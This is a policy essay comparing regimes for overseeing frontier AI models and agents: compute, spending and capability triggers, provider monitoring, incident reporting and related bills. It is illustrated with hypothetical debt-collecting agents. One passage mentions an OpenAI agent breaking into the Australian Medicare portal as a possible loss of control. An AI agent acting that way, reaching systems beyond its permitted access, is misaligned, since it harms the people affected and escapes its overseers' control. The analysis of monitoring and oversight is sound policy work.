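A full system of oversight needs rules for before and after a model's release, because withholding the weights works only before release, and customer checks, logs and classifiers work only once people use the model. The main proposals differ in what triggers a duty, which could be the compute used to train a model, the size of the company that built it, the model's test results, or the work an agent does.

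To compare these approaches, we can consider a firm with six employees that collects unpaid bills for gyms and dentists. It runs a thousand agents on a model it rents through a provider's API, and each agent uses a million tokens a day to look up accounts, write emails and take payments. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, the tokens cost about $1 million a year. An error in the firm's database leads 40 of the agents to demand money from people who owe nothing.

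### Training compute as a first filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes that a developer whose model crosses a training threshold should report it, test it for dangerous capabilities and watch for incidents after release. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a high threshold is practical because it spares smaller developers these duties without a special exemption. Only a developer that can spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a training run is likely to cross it.

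A filter needs regular adjustment, and two trends pull it in opposite directions. The growth of training runs is a reason to raise the threshold. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also cites research estimating that better algorithms do as much for language models every nine months as a doubling of training compute. After three years, a developer could match an older model with

1 ÷ 2^(36/9) = 1/16

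of the compute, so a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP might do what once took 10²⁶. That is a reason to lower the threshold. No single number can follow both trends, which is why the filter needs some other test behind it.

### Rules for the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) proposes attaching duties to the developer instead of the model. The duties would apply, for example, to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

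Some proponents of supervising AI companies compare them to banks. Once a medicine has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. Bad management can turn a bank's safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models, safeguards and security while millions of people use the models. Supervising the company would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or hundreds of small models working together.

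Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of rules about how people use AI. They cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. By their reading, a small business could have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's software decides who sees the ad.

Spending is easier to check than training compute because companies already keep accounts. A regulator could require large developers to monitor their customers' agents well. But the sample trigger counts spending on development, and a company that hosts other developers' open models might spend little on that while serving more agents than many developers. It would escape the duties unless the law also counted the volume of its service. An efficient developer could also build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion.

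### Tiers based on tested capability

A third design selects models by what they can do instead of by inputs. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would cover any model that performs well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a board based at NIST would develop the tests and revise them periodically. The provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and software at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, but would not need the agency's approval to release the model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wants Congress to replace fixed figures with a definition based on capabilities that a federal testing centre would keep up to date.

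This approach can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, and it gives a sensible basis for deciding how closely to monitor customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply stricter identity checks or longer data retention to their strongest models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings new duties. Warner's bill partly addresses this by giving government testers the model. But a company would still have to judge whether its model might be covered before handing it over.

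### Monitoring by the risk of the job

Srikumar and Nguyen want companies that deploy AI agents to monitor them most closely where a mistake would do the most harm. They complain that companies now decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets, which they compare to a hospital deciding which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. Companies can start without a new law, though Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it read.

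Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies can't rely on restricting agents instead of monitoring them, for example by running them in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment with few tools), because restrictions work only against failures that somebody predicted. In the case of the debt collectors, a sensible restriction would let agents contact only people on the firm's list of debtors. This would not have prevented the failure, because the error was in the list and all 40 agents would have obeyed the restriction.

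This design is weak because a company usually assigns its own risk level and saves money by choosing a low one. High-risk agents also need reviewers who understand the work, and a six-person firm may not have any to spare.

### What a regulator would learn about the debt collectors

The firm falls far below every numerical threshold. It trains no models and spends nothing on developing them. Its agents would need 123 years to use as much compute as the example training run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

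| What triggers duties | Who watches whom | What the regulator learns, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The regulator watches the model's developer | The model's compute and test results, around the time of release. It hears about the firm only if the developer finds the problem and has to report it |
| Company size | The regulator and auditors watch the provider, which watches its customers | At the next audit, whether the provider could have noticed a case like this |
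| Tested capability | Government testers examine the model | Before release, what the model can do. Nothing about the firm |
| Risk of the job | The firm watches its own agents | Exactly what the agents did, if the firm kept good logs, but probably only after people complain |

The firm provides the most detailed evidence, but the regulator must first have a reason to ask for it. To learn of a problem sooner, the regulator would need reports from a company that can observe the agents' activity, similar to the reports banks have long made about their customers.

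### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks screen payments with software, and their staff review the alerts. If a bank suspects that transactions worth $5,000 or more involve a crime, it generally has 30 days to send a suspicious-activity report to FinCEN, an office of the US Treasury. The report describes the customer, the payments and the reasons for suspicion. The bank must not tell the customer about it. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that police and other agencies can search.

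Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or 12,600 a day. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that complying with financial-crime rules costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. That figure covers far more than these reports.

Critics say that banks report a great deal and investigators use little of it. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 such banks around 2017. They had reviewed roughly 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports. At the median bank that kept track, police or prosecutors followed up on 4 percent of reports. If that share held for all the banks, there was about one follow-up for every 625 alerts. This rate may miss some use, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at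 the US tax authority have found that in more than four-fifths of the cases they recommended for prosecution, the main suspect already appeared in a filing under the same law. The database is therefore relevant to their work, but the filings did not necessarily start the cases.

Banks report so much partly because regulators can fine them for missing a crime but seldom penalise an unnecessary report. AI providers would face the same incentive. In the earlier example of 10 million tasks a day, the first check flagged about 10,100. A provider that reported every flag would send 3.7 million reports a year, nearly as many as all American financial institutions send together. If it reported only the 86 or so harmful tasks a day that a second check and a human reviewer confirmed, it would send about 31,000. A reporting law for agents should therefore require human review before a report is sent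 and count unfounded reports against the provider.

As in bank monitoring, harm is rare in AI activity, so most alerts are false. Both systems rely on private companies that already hold the records and can close an account. Ansari cites an argument that compute providers can act as regulatory intermediaries by securing systems, keeping records, verifying claims and enforcing rules. Ansari extends this argument to the companies that serve models.

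The comparison with bank monitoring fails mainly because agents' work has no common unit like money. A bank can add up a customer's payments, and the total gives some idea of how much harm is possible. A token count doesn't, because 40 agents pursuing the wrong people use as many tokens as any other 40. Agents run locally are also harder to monitor than cash held outside banks. People who want to spend large amounts of cash usually have to deposit some of it, and American banks report cash transactions above $10,000, but someone who runs an agent at home never has to route its activity through a model provider.

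Suspicious-activity reports would probably not have helped the people who received the false demands. The provider would have seen polite emails about overdue bills, and the bank would have seen small payments. Nobody had committed a crime, either. An employee of the firm would most likely have been the first to understand the problem, and would have had good reasons to keep quiet.

### Aviation's protected reports

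Aviation has a system for people in that position. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes warnings and makes the reports available for research. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

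Banks secretly report customers they suspect of crimes to the authorities, while pilots usually report their own mistakes to an organisation that wants to learn from them. If AI agents were covered by a system like the pilots', other debt collectors could have learned about the database error before they made it themselves. Such a system wouldn't catch fraudsters, because they don't report themselves. It would also miss mistakes that nobody at the firm noticed, whereas a pilot who has nearly hit another aircraft usually knows it. Regulators could combine the two systems, with protected reports for accidents and compulsory reports for suspected crimes.

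### What the United States is building

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the NSA to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability (Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump rejected it in May because it might weaken America's lead (The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*). The order's text rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

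Critics doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it looks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the government had still not published the framework in October. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a federal AI law, asserts in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Secrecy makes this claim hard to check. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. The government has a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train for them. It is much harder to justify secrecy about which companies the framework covers and what happens to a model that does badly.

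The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a more elaborate design that combines a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations with tiers based on company size. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

| Tier | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
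|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, undergo a yearly audit and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also give licensed outside assessors access to records, staff and systems; the assessors report at least every six months |

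Under the bill, the outside assessors would examine a company's "risk-monitoring", so they could check whether the company could detect dangerous agents. They would report to the Commerce Department, which could also suspend a model, or particular uses of it, in an emergency.

The 72-hour rule could have shortened one of last summer's delays. OpenAI had recorded its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. If the break-in counted as a "loss of control", OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, though to the US government rather than Australia's. The reports would be confidential, but the rule would not separate learning from punishment as aviation does, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could also sue developers who break the rules.

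The bill has three gaps. First, the Commerce Department could raise the training threshold but could not lower it when better algorithms made smaller models dangerous. Second, a company needs revenue to enter the upper tiers, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion developing a powerful model in private and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Third, the bill is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the harm done by the debt collectors would fall far below that level.

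The bill's sponsors present it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It may not advance soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### The Manchester Compact

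On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to reach an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. The compact would call for incident reports, independent safety checks and a way for people to intervene, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

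None of these needs a training threshold, so countries could agree on them without settling how to count compute. Incident reporting would probably bring the quickest benefit, because a shared list of national contacts would give companies a better place to report incidents than the general inbox OpenAI used in the Medicare case. Human control is harder to turn into a rule, because a country could sign in good faith without knowing how to comply. AISI has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

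### The danger of concentrated power

Broad monitoring of agents would give governments and a few companies a great deal of power. If people do much of their work and correspondence through agents, a duty to report suspicious activity would let officials define what is suspicious. Governments tend to widen such definitions. Congress passed the US bank-reporting law in 1970, mainly to catch tax evaders and organised crime, and in 2001 extended it to terrorist financing and more kinds of business.

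Providers would also gain power, because they would hold the records and decide who may run agents. Banks sometimes close accounts without giving a reason when a customer seems risky. If providers did the same, a firm could lose its agents and, as a result, its business. Monitoring also has fixed costs, which large providers can bear more easily than small ones.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that providers already screen their customers, so a law could limit that screening as well as require it. It could restrict how long providers keep records, require a warrant for their content and give customers a right of appeal. This reply works well against objections to unregulated monitoring by companies, but less well against objections to compulsory monitoring. A provider that screens by choice can stop, and its customers can move to one that keeps fewer records. A legal duty on every provider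 would remove that choice for everyone except people who run their own models.

Another reply is that a regulator can supervise the monitoring without general access to the logs of users' activity. An auditor could set up test accounts, have agents send false invoices to one another and measure how many the provider catches. The regulator would then receive the error rates and reports on the few cases that human reviewers had confirmed.

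The leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding. In the version described in a Lawfare essay, every frontier developer would have to obey the body's rules, but could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The essay argues that careful design can prevent both capture by the industry and stifling regulation. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI. In a group that small, one or two companies could dominate the rule-making, and all of them would share an interest in rules that newcomers cannot afford.

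Monitoring agents according to the risk of their jobs concentrates power least, because each deployer keeps its own logs and nobody can search them all at once. But it leaves the records with the company that has the most reason to alter them, so the regulator would need tamper-evident logs and matching records from banks and other services.
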